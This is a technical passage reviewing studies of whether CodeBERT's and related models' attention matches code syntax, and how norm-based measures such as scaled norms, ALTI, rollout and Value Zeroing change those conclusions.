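Lowering the threshold to 0.05 would allow up to 19 strong links per token. Recall would then rise or stay the same, while precision would probably fall as weaker and less reliable links were included. Wan and colleagues chose 0.3 to select high-confidence weights while keeping enough data. They left the effect of the threshold to future work, so the 67% figure applies only to a threshold of 0.3.

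Splitting names into subwords can narrow the selection further. Wan and colleagues write that they represent each word by averaging its subwords' representations. If they averaged attention weights the same way, many links to long names would fall below the threshold, and the strong links would overrepresent keywords and punctuation.

### A test that starts from the tree

Shen and colleagues tested the reverse, whether grammatical relations in code have strong attention links. They built the CodeSyntax dataset from 18,701 Python and 13,711 Java functions, using standard parsers to mark about 1.3 million relations in Python and 0.9 million in Java. Each relation runs from one part of a construction to another, such as from "if" to its "else", from the target of an assignment to its value, or from a function's name to its arguments. The functions come from CodeSearchNet, excluding any that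 CodeBERT or CuBERT, another code model in the study, had seen in training. Wan and colleagues, by contrast, had sampled from CodeSearchNet's training data, which CodeBERT had seen.

For each relation, the test finds which token in the function receives the most attention from the token where the relation starts. The result is correct if that token is the first one in the part where the relation ends. When a token was split into subwords, the team added up the subwords' weights, as Clark and colleagues had done. They scored every head on every type of relation, kept the best head for each type, and averaged those heads' scores over the types.

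The two studies can classify the same link differently. In `total = price + tax`, the parts of the assignment are `total`, `=` and the whole sum `price + tax`, and the parts of the sum are `price`, `+` and `tax`.

| Link | Sibling tokens? | Relation in CodeSyntax? |
|---|---|---|
| "total" to "=" | yes, but adjacent | no |
| "total" to "price" | no | yes, target to value |
| "price" to "tax" | yes | yes, left to right operand |

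A head that linked every target to the start of its value would score well on CodeSyntax but often poorly on agreement. The studies also treat inactive heads differently. If a head has no strong link from a token, that token doesn't affect the head's agreement score. CodeSyntax counts every relation, so even when all of a head's weights are tiny, its score depends on whether the largest one points to the correct token.

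The most useful part of the study is the comparison with simple rules. An offset rule selects the token a fixed number of places to the right, and a keyword rule selects the next occurrence of a given keyword. Shen and colleagues tried every offset from 0 to 512 and every keyword of the language, then kept the best for each type of relation, as they had with the heads. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers. In the "any token" columns, an answer is correct if it falls anywhere in the part of the code where the relation ends, such as the body of a loop.

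| | Python, first token | Python, any token | Java, first token | Java, any token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offset rule | 43.6 | 63.6 | 52.7 | 69.4 |
| Keyword rule | 15.7 | 22.2 | 22.4 | 40.9 |
| Better of the two rules | 49.4 | 66.8 | 60.4 | 75.7 |
| CuBERT | 39.2 | 64.3 | 39.7 | 72.1 |
| CodeBERT | 33.1 | 56.0 | 36.3 | 62.7 |
| RoBERTa | 34.5 | 49.4 | 34.7 | 59.8 |

CodeBERT scores between 6.7 and 16.4 points below the offset rule in all four columns. The gap narrows but remains when more guesses are allowed. If an answer counts as correct when any of the 20 highest weights falls on the first token, CodeBERT reaches 89.2% in Python, and a combination of 20 rules reaches 96.3%.

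These averages weight every type of relation equally, so rare ones such as "try" statements with a "finally" block count as much as function calls, which occur in nearly every function. The paper's 34 separate scores for Python confirm this, since their plain average is 43.6 for the offset rule and 39.2 for CuBERT. Weighting the types by frequency probably wouldn't help the models, though, because the offset rule also wins on the most common types, including attributes, calls and assignments.

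### Which relations the heads find

Shen and colleagues report scores for each relation only for CuBERT, because it did better than CodeBERT. In Python, CuBERT's best heads beat the offset rule on 10 of the 34 relation types, tied on 4 and lost on 20. The examples below give the best offset in brackets.

| Relation in Python | Best CuBERT head | Offset rule |
|---|---|---|
| "if" to its "else" | 92.7 | 5.7 (17 tokens) |
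| "try" body to its exception handler | 39.1 | 7.9 (8 tokens) |
| "if" to the start of its body | 31.5 | 23.1 (7 tokens) |
| object to its attribute | 76.7 | 82.3 (2 tokens) |
| target of an assignment to its value | 39.8 | 71.2 (2 tokens) |
| function name to its first argument | 59.3 | 93.2 (2 tokens) |
| "for" to the collection it runs through | 34.1 | 77.4 (3 tokens) |

The offset rule does so well on calls because the argument comes two tokens after the name, as in `len(x)`, in nearly every call that has arguments and a simple name. The rule fails on "if" and "else" because the code between them can have any length. The head does clearly better there, with 92.7% correct.

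But finding an "else" doesn't require the tree either, because the next "else" after an "if" is usually the right one. The exceptions are nested statements. The team examined 50 of the head's errors on this relation in each language, and in 34 of the Python errors and 42 of the Java errors, the code had nested "if" statements or several close together. In one Python example, the "if" block contained a loop, and the head attended to "while" instead of the later "else". This looks more like searching for a nearby keyword than parsing.

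Many of the other errors are near misses. For calls, 45 of the 50 Python errors went to a bracket instead of the argument; for assignments, 22 went to the equals sign; and for "for" loops, 46 went to the blank space before the body. A programmer might accept some of these answers, since the opening bracket marks where the arguments start. The strict scoring therefore underestimates how often the heads attend to the right area, which helps explain why CuBERT gains 25 points in Python when any token of the target counts.

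Not all of this gain reflects grammar. In Java, a semicolon ends each simple statement, so it is often the last token of the part where a relation ends. When Shen and colleagues counted only that last token as correct, CuBERT clearly beat the rules. They then removed semicolons from both the correct answers and the tokens the head could choose, and CuBERT fell below the rules. Its advantage had come from attending to a very frequent token that happened to be in the right place. The bracket-and-comma head described above would get its agreement score in the same way.

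Another group of errors suggests that the heads link tokens with the same name, a relation that neither study counts. For the relation from an "if" body to the matching "else" body, 38 of the 50 Python errors linked the starting token to another token with the same name. Suppose the "if" body starts with `count = 1` and later prints `count`, while the "else" body starts with `stop()`. The head should attend from the first `count` to `stop`, but it attends to the second `count` instead. These two tokens are usually far apart in the syntax tree, so the link would also lower an agreement score.

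Programmers see two uses of the same variable as connected, and they call this connection data flow because a value passes from one place in the program to another. The connection also helps with the task that code models train on, since a hidden name is easier to predict from another occurrence of it. Wan and colleagues leave data flow, among other aspects of code, to later work. If attention matches the syntax tree poorly, much of it may therefore still follow other relations in the program's structure.

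### The same test on English

Shen and colleagues ran the same test on English sentences with known grammatical relations to check whether the heads failed on code because attention weights are a poor way to find grammar. CodeBERT's best heads were right 59.3% of the time on English, about 12 points above the offset rule's 47.1%, whereas on Python they scored more than 10 points below the rule. RoBERTa reached 62.7% on English.

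The heads may do worse than the rule because code puts a bracket, an equals sign or a keyword between the two related tokens, and these frequent tokens receive the attention instead. The paper's hand-sorted errors fit this explanation. The paper offers distance as one reason, since no type of relation in the English data spans more than ten tokens on average, while some types in code span more than 100. But distance can't be the main reason, because the heads trail the rule by the most at short range. In Python, the largest deficits are for relations whose best offset is two or three tokens, such as the one from "for" to its collection.

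RoBERTa, which Shen and colleagues say was not trained on code, scores slightly higher than CodeBERT in Python under the strict scoring (34.5% against 33.1%) and slightly lower in Java. They conclude that training on code did little to improve the match with syntax. This conclusion is too strong for the looser scoring, where CodeBERT leads RoBERTa by 6.6 points in Python and 2.9 in Java.

CodeBERT's training on code started from RoBERTa's parameters, so a head that links matching brackets or items in a list could have learned to do so from English text, which also has brackets and lists. Wan and colleagues didn't score RoBERTa, so we can't attribute their 67% agreement score to CodeBERT's training on code.

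### Comparing models by their best heads

The two studies rank GraphCodeBERT and CodeBERT in opposite order. GraphCodeBERT's best head has a lower agreement score than CodeBERT's, 59% against 67.25%. On CodeSyntax in Python, GraphCodeBERT scores higher, 39.3% against 33.1%, though still below the offset rule's 43.6%. Shen and colleagues take its higher score as a sign that training on data flow helps with syntax. The agreement scores don't directly contradict this, because a model could have one very precise head and miss most relations, while another covers more relations with less precise heads.

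Model size may also matter, but these results don't isolate its effect. CuBERT has 340 million parameters to CodeBERT's 125 million and scores higher in every column of the table. It also has more than twice as many heads, which is an advantage in a test that keeps the best head for each relation. The models' training data differs too. GraphCodeBERT has the same number of layers and heads as CodeBERT but matches CuBERT's score in Python, so that improvement doesn't require a larger model.

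## What does an attention weight leave out?

A token's contribution depends on the length of the vector being weighted as well as on the attention weight, so a large weight on a very short vector adds almost nothing. Later steps in each layer also change how much of the contribution remains. Counting attention by token type and comparing it with the syntax tree both miss these effects, because they assume that a token with a larger weight contributes more. Researchers have found ways to measure the effects, mostly on BERT and other models of English. Several of the studies include RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as CodeBERT.

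### The length of the transformed vector

A head adds up its weighted value vectors, and the layer then multiplies the result by another matrix. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, start from the fact that these steps can swap places, because multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each term first and then adding. A head's output for token $i$ is therefore

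$$y_i = \Big(\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,(x_j W_V + b_V)\Big) W_O = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (xW_V + b_V)\,W_O.$$

Here $x_j$ is the vector at the attended position, $W_V$ is the head's value matrix, $b_V$ is a constant vector fixed by training, and $W_O$ is the part of the output matrix that belongs to this head. The result $f(x)$ is the transformed vector, which again has 768 numbers. The rewriting involves no approximation. It shows that the output is a sum with one vector per attended token, and that the length of each is the attention weight times the length of $f(x)$. This product, written ‖αf(x)‖, is the scaled norm. (A norm is the ordinary length of a vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.)

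Suppose the transformed vectors in the worked example for "return" have the norms in the third column:

| Attended position | Attention weight | Norm of f(x) | Scaled norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| start token | 0.70 | 0.2 | 0.14 |
| "if" | 0.10 | 1.5 | 0.15 |
| "x" | 0.20 | 2.0 | 0.40 |

The start token receives the most attention (70%) but accounts for the smallest share of the total length (20%), while "x" accounts for 58%.

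To find out whether this happens in practice, Kobayashi and colleagues ran BERT on the 992 Wikipedia passages that Clark and colleagues had used. In an average head, the standard deviation of the norms was 0.22 times their mean. The spread was widest in head 4 of layer 2, where the norms ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. Even a ratio as small as 0.22 can hide large differences for a few tokens. If 3 of 122 tokens had a norm of 0.1 and the rest a norm of 1, the ratio would be 0.14, but the weights on those three tokens would overstate their contribution tenfold.

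The short vectors tend to have large weights. The team measured this with Spearman's rank correlation, which compares two orderings and runs from −1 (exactly reversed) to 1 (identical). The correlation between weight and norm was −0.69 for the end token (BERT's separator), −0.34 for the start token, −0.25 for commas and periods, and −0.06 for all other tokens. Special tokens therefore contribute much less than you would expect from their weights, which supports the no-op reading by Clark and colleagues. This also fits their gradient test, because a small change in a weight changes the head's output by that amount times $f(x)$, which is short for the end token.

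A transformed vector depends only on the attended token, not on the token that attends to it, so within one head and one passage an end token's vector has a single norm, however much the weights on it vary. The −0.69 must therefore come mostly from differences between heads and between passages. The team's comparison of individual heads supports this, as most heads give the end token either a high average weight and a short vector or a low average weight and a longer one.

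Word frequency has a similar effect. When Kobayashi and colleagues ranked words from most to least frequent in BERT's training text, the rank had a correlation of 0.75 with the vector norm and 0.06 with the attention weight. Without special tokens, commas and periods, the correlations were 0.69 and 0.28. Common words seem to contribute less in BERT mainly because their vectors are shorter. If the same is true of CodeBERT, its attention weights overstate the contribution of frequent tokens such as brackets and commas.

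None of this proves that the scaled norm picks out the right tokens, so the team also tested it on a task with known answers. They trained a Transformer to translate German into English, used its attention to guess which German word corresponds to each English one, and compared the guesses with human alignments. In the better of two set-ups, choosing the German word with the largest weight gave an error rate of 29.8% in the best layer. Choosing the one with the largest scaled norm lowered it to 25.0%, compared with 28.4% for the alignment tool fast_align and 21.0% for another, GIZA++. In the other set-up, the error rate was 47.7% with weights and 41.4% with norms.

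### Direction

A norm leaves out a vector's direction, so two tokens can both look like large contributors even when their vectors nearly cancel. Suppose they add (3, 0) and (−3, 0.5) to a head's output. Their norms are 3 and about 3.04, but their sum is (0, 0.5), which has a norm of only 0.5. If a third token adds (0, 1), the output becomes (0, 1.5), and most of it comes from the token with the smallest norm.

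The scaled norm correctly measures the effect of removing one token from the sum if all weights stay fixed. For example, removing only the first token would change the output from (0, 1.5) to (−3, 1.5), a change of exactly 3. But the scaled norm is misleading as a measure of where the final output came from.

ALTI, a method by Javier Ferrando and colleagues, addresses the second question. According to *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023), ALTI measures the distance between each transformed vector and the output by adding up the absolute differences between their entries. In the example, the distances are 4.5, 4 and 0.5. The third token ranks first because its vector is closest to the output.

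Vectors from different heads can also cancel. If one head adds (2, 0) from the token "x" and another adds (−2, 0), the two norms sum to 4, although the layer receives nothing from "x". Kobayashi and colleagues therefore add up a token's vectors over all heads before measuring the norm. Averaging norms over heads skips this step and can overstate a token's contribution to the layer.

### The residual connection and layer normalization

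After the heads, the residual connection adds the layer's input vector to their combined output. It gives each token a second route to its own output, one that no attention weight records. Layer normalization follows. It subtracts the mean of the 768 numbers, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each number by a trained factor and adds a trained constant:

$$\text{LN}(y) = \frac{y - m(y)}{s(y)} \odot \gamma + \beta.$$

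Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, show that the output of layer normalization also splits exactly into one part per token, plus a constant β that belongs to no token. This works because the mean $m$ of a sum is the sum of the means, and the same standard deviation $s(y)$ divides every part. A part $y_j$ of the input becomes $(y_j - m(y_j))/s(y) \odot \gamma$ in the output.

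With every part in hand, the team could compare what a token receives from others with what it keeps of itself. Their context-mixing ratio for token $i$ is

$$r_i = \frac{\lVert \text{part from other tokens} \rVert}{\lVert \text{part from other tokens} \rVert + \lVert \text{part from token } i \rVert}.$$

If the other tokens add a vector of length 2 and the token's own part has length 8, the ratio is 20%. The table shows the average ratio on the Wikipedia passages, in percent, as the measure includes more of the layer.

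| What the measure includes | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 97.1 | 95.8 |
| Scaled norms | 85.2 | 84.4 |
| Weights, with attention and residual assumed equal | 48.6 | 47.9 |
| Scaled norms and the actual residual vector | 22.3 | 19.6 |
| The same, after layer normalization | 18.8 | 16.2 |

A token in RoBERTa takes 96% of its new vector from other tokens when measured by attention weights alone, but only 16% when the measure covers the whole attention block. The residual vector, which is the token's own vector from before the block, is much longer than anything the heads add. This is partly because the heads in BERT-base tend to shorten the vectors they transform and partly because large weights fall on short vectors. The trained factors in layer normalization then reduce the heads' share slightly further. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that the heads' small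 share explains why models in earlier research kept nearly the same accuracy after researchers removed many heads or made their weights uniform.

*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* disputes the conclusion that BERT mixes so little. The vector that the residual connection carries into layer 9 already contains what eight earlier layers mixed in, yet the ratio counts all of it as the token's own. Roughly, if each of 12 layers kept 81.2% of a token's vector and these shares multiplied, only about 8% of the original would remain after the last layer. The ratio is better understood as the amount of new mixing per layer, and a small amount in each layer is enough to change a token's vector almost completely over the whole network.

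The ratio also depends on whether the token is masked. In the middle and later layers of BERT, masked tokens took 19 to 30% from context, compared with an overall average of 15 to 20%. This makes sense because the model has to predict a masked token from its surroundings, but mostly has to preserve a visible one. Wan and colleagues, like others who study attention in CodeBERT, usually give it complete functions with no masked tokens. They may therefore be observing the model when context is least useful to it.

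### The feed-forward network

The second half of each layer is the feed-forward network, which holds about two thirds of the layer's parameters. It can't bring in information from other positions, but it can amplify one contribution to the mixed vector it receives and shrink another.

Splitting the network's output by token is harder because the network contains an activation function, which isn't linear. A simple activation function keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0. (BERT uses a smoother version.) If one token contributes 2 to a number inside the network and another contributes −3, the sum is −1 and the function returns 0. Applying the function to each contribution separately and then adding the results would give 2 + 0 = 2 instead of the correct 0.

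Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*, solve this with integrated gradients. The method raises all inputs together from zero to their actual values and credits each input with its part of the change in the output. Because the activation function $g$ acts on a plain sum here, the credit has a simple form. If token $j$ contributes $a_j$ and all contributions add up to $s$, it gets

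$$a_j \cdot \frac{g(s)}{s}.$$

If two tokens contribute 3 and −1, the sum is 2, the simple function returns 2, and the tokens get credits of 3 and −1. If they contribute 2 and −3, the sum is −1, the function returns 0, and both tokens get 0. The credits always add up to the output, as an exact decomposition requires, but other ways of dividing the output could also meet this condition.

The team computed a table of token-to-token contributions before and after each feed-forward network and measured the change as 1 minus the rank correlation between the two tables. For BERT-base, the change averaged 0.21 across layers, with larger values in layer 3 and layers 9 to 11. Many of the pairs whose links the networks strengthened most belonged together in the language, such as two pieces of one word or two words of a fixed expression. How often two words occur together explained little of this strengthening,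 with correlations between 0.06 and 0.14. If CodeBERT's feed-forward networks behave the same way, they do part of the work of putting a split name back together, and attention weights don't show that part.

The rest of the layer, however, undoes most of the feed-forward network's change to the table of contributions. A second residual connection adds back the vector from before the network, which in most layers is more than twice as long as the network's output. A second layer normalization then shrinks the few entries in which the network's output is unusually large. When Kobayashi and colleagues ignored the 1% of entries with the smallest normalization factors (about 8 of the 768), the change fell from 0.21 to 0.09. Other models in the study, including RoBERTa, gave similar results.

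### Mixing across layers

Even an exact account of one layer only says which positions in the previous layer a token drew on, not which input tokens. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways to trace attention back to the input. Both average the weights over the heads of a layer and allow for the residual connection by mixing the attention table $W$ in equal parts with the identity matrix $I$, which represents a token's link to itself:

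$$A = 0.5\,W + 0.5\,I.$$

Attention rollout then multiplies the weights along every path through the layers and adds up the paths. Suppose that, after this adjustment, "return" in layer 2 draws 0.6 from its own position, 0.3 from the position of "x" and 0.1 from that of "if". In layer 1, those three positions drew 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8 from the token "if". The rollout from "return" to "if" is

$$0.6 \times 0.1 + 0.3 \times 0.4 + 0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.26.$$

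The second layer alone would suggest 0.1, since most of what "return" gets from "if" arrives through "x" and through its own earlier vector.

Attention flow treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and calculates how much could pass through the network at once. The narrowest pipe limits each path, so the three paths carry 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1, for a total of 0.5. Flow takes much more computation. By the published estimate, its running time grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, so a function twice as long takes sixteen times as long to process.

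Abnar and Zuidema tested both methods on a six-layer Transformer that they had trained to predict whether the next verb should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the answer depends on "key". In their blank-out test, they replaced each input word in turn with a marker for an unknown word and recorded how far the probability of the right answer fell. The blank-out scores had a rank correlation of 0.29 with the last layer's weights, 0.71 with rollout and 0.70 with flow. The first layer's weights reached 0.69 without any tracing, which is plausible because each position there still holds only its own token. On a compressed version of BERT that classified the sentiment of film reviews, they compared raw weights, rollout and flow with gradients instead of blank-out scores, and the correlations were low, at 0.09, 0.13 and 0.14 respectively.

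Rollout has two weaknesses. It starts from attention weights without norms, and it assumes that attention and the residual connection contribute equally, although attention's measured share is closer to a fifth. *GlobEnc* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2022) replaced the weights in rollout with the norm-based measures and added the parts of the layer one at a time. It compared the results with gradients multiplied by the input, which estimate how strongly each input word affects the classifier's output. For BERT fine-tuned on film reviews, the correlation with this estimate was −0.11 for rolled-out weights, 0.44 for scaled norms, and 0.73 for norms that included the actual residual vector.

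Adding only the first layer normalization lowered the correlation to −0.21, and adding the second as well raised it to 0.77. Modarressi and colleagues found that the most extreme trained factors in the two normalizations counteract each other, so a measure that stops after the first includes a distortion that the second would partly undo. An exact decomposition of half a layer can therefore describe the whole model less accurately than a cruder measure does.

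All of these methods reduce each contribution to a single number per layer, which discards direction again. Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023) avoid this in *DecompX* by carrying the separate vectors of each input token through all layers and converting them into numbers only at the prediction. They report that this consistently beats earlier vector-based and gradient-based methods in standard faithfulness tests, which check whether an explanation correctly identifies what caused the output.

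Simple rollout is still in use. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) applies it, with the original half-and-half assumption, to an image model. *GMAR* (2025), another method for image models, still multiplies the layers but uses gradients to account for differences between heads. The 16 to 19% measured in BERT and RoBERTa shows that the value of one half needs checking for image models, though not that it is wrong for them. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) is more cautious, using "information flow" only for the propagation that the rollout table encodes, not for the exact changes in the model's vectors.

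Abnar and Zuidema warned that the causal masking in text-generating models biases both of their methods towards the first tokens. *AtMan* (2023) adapted rollout to a text-generating model and used it to find the passages that answer a question. Rollout's average precision was 23.1, compared with 73.7 for the paper's own method.

### Predicting the effect of removing a word

*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* compares many of these measures on the blank-out test and adds another, Value Zeroing. To find out how much "return" depends on "x" in a layer, Value Zeroing sets the value vector of "x" to zero in every head but leaves the queries and keys alone, so the attention weights don't change. It then runs the rest of the layer and measures how much the direction of the output vector for "return" changes. This measurement includes the effects of the feed-forward network, both residual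 connections and both normalizations without any decomposition.

The test sentences came from 4,276 examples of grammatical agreement, half of them reserved for evaluation. In each, BERT has to fill a gap. For example, it must choose between "do" and "does" in "The pictures of Martha ___ not disgust Anne". The correct answer depends on a known cue word, here "pictures". Raw attention weights did worse than random numbers at identifying these cue words.

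The table shows the blank-out results for pre-trained BERT next to the gradient results from GlobEnc. Both columns are rank correlations, and both studies used rollout to combine the layers.

| Measure | Gradients, film reviews | Blank-out, agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | −0.11 | −0.10 |
| Scaled norms | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Norms and residual | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Norms, residual and first normalization | −0.21 | −0.08 |
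| Norms, residual and both normalizations (GlobEnc) | 0.77 | −0.01 |
| ALTI | not tested | 0.17 |
| Value Zeroing | not tested | 0.26 |

Scaled norms do better than weights in both columns, as they did in the translation experiment, so this improvement doesn't depend on a single reference. Adding the residual connection raises the correlation from 0.44 to 0.73 in one study but lowers it from 0.19 to 0.03 in the other. The studies differ in their task, the position they trace back from and their reference, so the table can't show which difference is responsible. Gradients are also a doubtful reference, because different gradient methods often disagree about which words matter.

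The blank-out column is also hard to reconcile with the 0.71 that Abnar and Zuidema got from rolled-out weights on a very similar grammatical task. Their model had six layers and was trained only on that task, while BERT has twelve layers and was trained to predict any hidden word. A method that traces information well in a small, specialised network may not do so in a larger, general one.

Value Zeroing ranks first, but its correlation of 0.26 is still weak, and fine-tuning BERT on the task raises it only to 0.31. The comparison may favour Value Zeroing slightly, because it removes information, as the blank-out test does, while the other measures use only an unchanged run of the model.

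The blank-out test itself may cause part of the gap. Replacing a word changes its query and key as well as its value, so the other tokens' attention weights change too. The fall in probability therefore reflects both the loss of the word and the change in attention, but a score computed from the original attention weights can account only for the loss.

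## What changes in CodeBERT when vector norms are counted?

Counting the length of the transformed vectors as well as the attention weights moves CodeBERT's start and end tokens from first place to below identifiers and punctuation. Its best heads also seem to match the syntax tree much better, with the top agreement score rising from 67.8% to 83.4%. Both results come from a preliminary study by Saad and Sharma in the new-ideas track of ICSE 2024, a software engineering conference. The result on start and end tokens agrees with earlier work on BERT and hardly depends on the method of counting. The result on the syntax tree is harder to trust because it depends on a rescaling step that the paper mentions only in a figure caption.

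### Special tokens contribute little

For each function, Saad and Sharma extracted tables of the attention weights, the norms of the transformed vectors, and the scaled norms from every head. They averaged the values by layer and by token category. The categories, which follow the official grammars of Java and Python, are keywords, identifiers, literals (numbers and strings written into the code), operators and "special symbols". Special symbols are the program's own punctuation, such as brackets and commas, not the start and end tokens that the model adds.

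The special tokens have the highest average weights, but their average scaled norms are lower than those of identifiers and punctuation. Saad and Sharma take this as support for the no-op reading.

Measuring a token's contribution requires multiplying its attention weight by the norm of its transformed vector within each head before averaging across heads. Suppose one head gives the start token a weight of 0.80 and a transformed vector with a norm of 0.1, while another gives it a weight of 0.02 and a norm of 2. Multiplying the average weight (0.41) by the average norm (1.05) gives about 0.43, but the products within each head are 0.08 and 0.04, so the average contribution is only 0.06.

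Counting norms also removes most of the disagreement between averages and totals, which can rank different types of token first when only weights are used. With scaled norms, the special tokens have the lower average, and there are only two of them in an input containing only code, so their total must be lower too. When merging subwords, Saad and Sharma average over the pieces of a split name. This probably lowers the figures for identifiers, but identifiers still come out ahead.

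Punctuation may behave differently in CodeBERT than in BERT. Kobayashi and colleagues found that commas and periods in BERT, much like special tokens, get large attention weights but contribute little. In CodeBERT, brackets and commas contribute more than the special tokens. The two measurements aren't strictly comparable, because Kobayashi and colleagues summed the values in each category instead of averaging them. But a difference would make sense, since a misplaced bracket can change what a program does or stop it from running, while a missing comma rarely changes an English sentence much.

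### Where weights and norms offset each other

Saad and Sharma show the offset directly with pairs of maps for the Java functions, one of weights and one of norms. They highlight regions for the start token, the end token and literals where one is high and the other low. The maps for the special tokens match what Kobayashi and colleagues found in BERT, but the result for literals is new. In BERT, tokens other than special tokens and punctuation showed almost no relation between weight and norm. The difference may arise because the surrounding code seldom depends on the wording of a string, such as an error message, so a head can attend to the string without passing on much of its content.

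The paper doesn't give a correlation for any category, so the strength of the offset in CodeBERT remains unknown. Saad and Sharma could have computed a rank correlation, like those Kobayashi and colleagues reported for BERT, from the tables they had already extracted. The paper also doesn't print maps for identifiers, keywords, operators or punctuation.

Saad and Sharma also use the offset to explain how the averages change from layer to layer. In Python, the average weight of keywords falls from layer 1 to layer 2 and stays about the same until layer 4, while their average scaled norm rises from layer 1 to layer 3. Identifiers show a similar contrast. More generally, the weights are flat in layers 2 to 4 and 5 to 8, where the scaled norms peak or dip. They suggest that weight and norm may be cancelling each other out.

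This explanation doesn't fit the pattern well. If the norm fell as the weight rose, their product would be steadier than either factor. Here the weight is steady and the product changes, so the change probably comes from the norm. For example, if a keyword's weight is 0.01 in two successive layers and its norm grows from 1 to 2, its scaled norm grows from 0.01 to 0.02.

The layers may simply work on different scales. Attention weights sum to 1 in every layer, so their averages can be compared across layers. Norms have no fixed total, and each layer's own value and output matrices can lengthen the transformed vectors of all tokens at once. Dividing each category's scaled norm by its layer's total would separate a real shift towards keywords from a general increase in length.

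A layer with larger norms isn't necessarily better at connecting related tokens, either. In one set-up of the translation experiment by Kobayashi and colleagues, the layer with the largest average scaled norm produced the most accurate word alignments, with an error rate of 25.0%. In the other set-up, the layer with the largest average scaled norm had an error rate of 83.0%, twice that of the best layer.

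Saad and Sharma write that the ranking of the categories appears "consistent" between weights and scaled norms. This can't include the special tokens, which fall from the top of the ranking, so they presumably mean only the tokens of the program itself. Their derivation also leaves out the constant vector that the value step adds, although Kobayashi and colleagues include it. Omitting it from the calculation would change the norms. However, their description of the published code mentions a file with an implementation of RoBERTa, so their code may take its vectors from the running model, with the constant already in them.

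### Agreement with the syntax tree

Saad and Sharma used only the Python functions for the comparison with the syntax tree. They computed Wan and colleagues' agreement score twice for each head, once from the attention weights and once from the scaled norms, rescaled to between 0 and 1. The table shows the highest score in each layer as a percentage.

| Layer | Attention weights | Scaled norms | Difference |
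|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54.8 | 83.4 | +28.6 |
| 3 | 34.0 | 27.9 | −6.1 |
| 4 | 38.8 | 76.7 | +37.9 |
| 5 | 34.7 | 63.9 | +29.2 |
| 7 | 27.0 | 26.1 | −0.9 |
| 10 | 57.0 | 59.5 | +2.5 |
| 11 (printed as 10) | 67.8 | 66.6 | −1.2 |
| 12 | 37.4 | 48.1 | +10.7 |

For layer 1, the paper states only that the score for norms is 2.6 times the score for weights. Its text gives no scores for layers 6, 8 and 9.

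The paper lists layer 10 twice, once among the layers where norms lead and once among those where weights lead. The table assigns the second pair of scores to layer 11, where Wan and colleagues found their best head and for which the paper lists no other scores. This assignment is inferred from the numbers, and Saad and Sharma have not made the correction themselves.

The paper concludes that scaled norms capture syntactic structure better than weights alone, but acknowledges that weights do better in some layers. The margins broadly support this claim, since norms lead by up to 37.9 points and trail by at most 6.1. But nearly all the improvement is in the early layers. In layers 10 and 11, where the weights already score well, norms make almost no difference.

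Counting norms also puts the highest-scoring head in layer 2 instead of layer 11. Wan and colleagues had attributed the high scores in deep layers to those layers' greater ability to capture distant relations. Layer 2 is an early layer, where they had found a head that mostly attends to the next token.

Each row of the table compares the best head by weight with the best head by norm, which can be different heads. The figures for layer 4 therefore don't show that a single head's score rose from 38.8% to 76.7%. One head might score 38.8% by weight and 30% by norm, while another scores 20% by weight and 76.7% by norm.

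### How the rescaling affects the score

The scaled norms need a cut-off for strong links, as the weights do, but the paper doesn't include its value, which may or may not also be 0.3. The caption also leaves out how the norms were converted to a 0-to-1 range. Several methods would do this, and they select very different links. Suppose that, before conversion, the scaled norms from one token to six others are 0.60, 0.45, 0.30, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.10, and the largest value in the head's table for that function is 4.00.

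| Divide by | Rescaled values | Links above 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest value for this token (0.60) | 1.00, 0.75, 0.50, 0.42, 0.33, 0.17 | 5 |
| Sum for this token (1.90) | 0.32, 0.24, 0.16, 0.13, 0.11, 0.05 | 1 |
| Largest value in the table (4.00) | 0.15, 0.11, 0.08, 0.06, 0.05, 0.03 | 0 |

With attention weights, a token can have at most three strong links. Norm-based scores keep this limit only if each is divided by the sum of the token's scores. Dividing by the token's largest score instead gives every token at least one strong link, even if the head adds almost nothing there.

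The caption refers to scaling the "maps", and the paper uses "attention map" for a head's whole table, so it seems most likely that each value was divided by the largest in the table. This can make the 0.3 threshold very strict. In one BERT head, Kobayashi and colleagues measured vector norms between 0.96 and 12.66. If a function contained both extremes and one token put all its attention on the longest vector, the table's maximum would be 12.66. If another token put all its attention on the shortest vector, that link would be rescaled to 0.08, far below 0.3, despite having the largest possible attention weight.

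A stricter selection can raise the agreement score without matching the tree any better. Suppose a function has 60 pairs of siblings and, when a head's links are sorted from strongest to weakest, 5 of the first 6 and 16 of the first 30 connect siblings.

| Links kept | Sibling pairs among them | Agreement score | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 | 83% | 8% | 0.15 |
| 30 | 16 | 53% | 27% | 0.36 |

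The links are in the same order in both rows and only the cut-off differs, yet the scores differ about as much as those for norms and weights in layer 2. If norms kept fewer links than weights in the real data, that alone could explain some of the reported improvement, but if they kept more, the improvement would be more impressive than it looks. The paper reports neither the number of links nor the recall.

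Dividing by the largest value in the table also discards part of what the norm is supposed to measure, the differences between heads in the length of the vectors they add to the layer's output. A head that adds very short vectors gets the same range from 0 to 1 as a head that adds long ones, so the values can only be used to compare tokens within a head. Every head also gets at least one value of 1 in every function, so even a head that spreads its attention thinly would usually reach the minimum of 100 strong links that Wan and colleagues set. If links were measured by attention weight, the same head could have too few strong ones to qualify.

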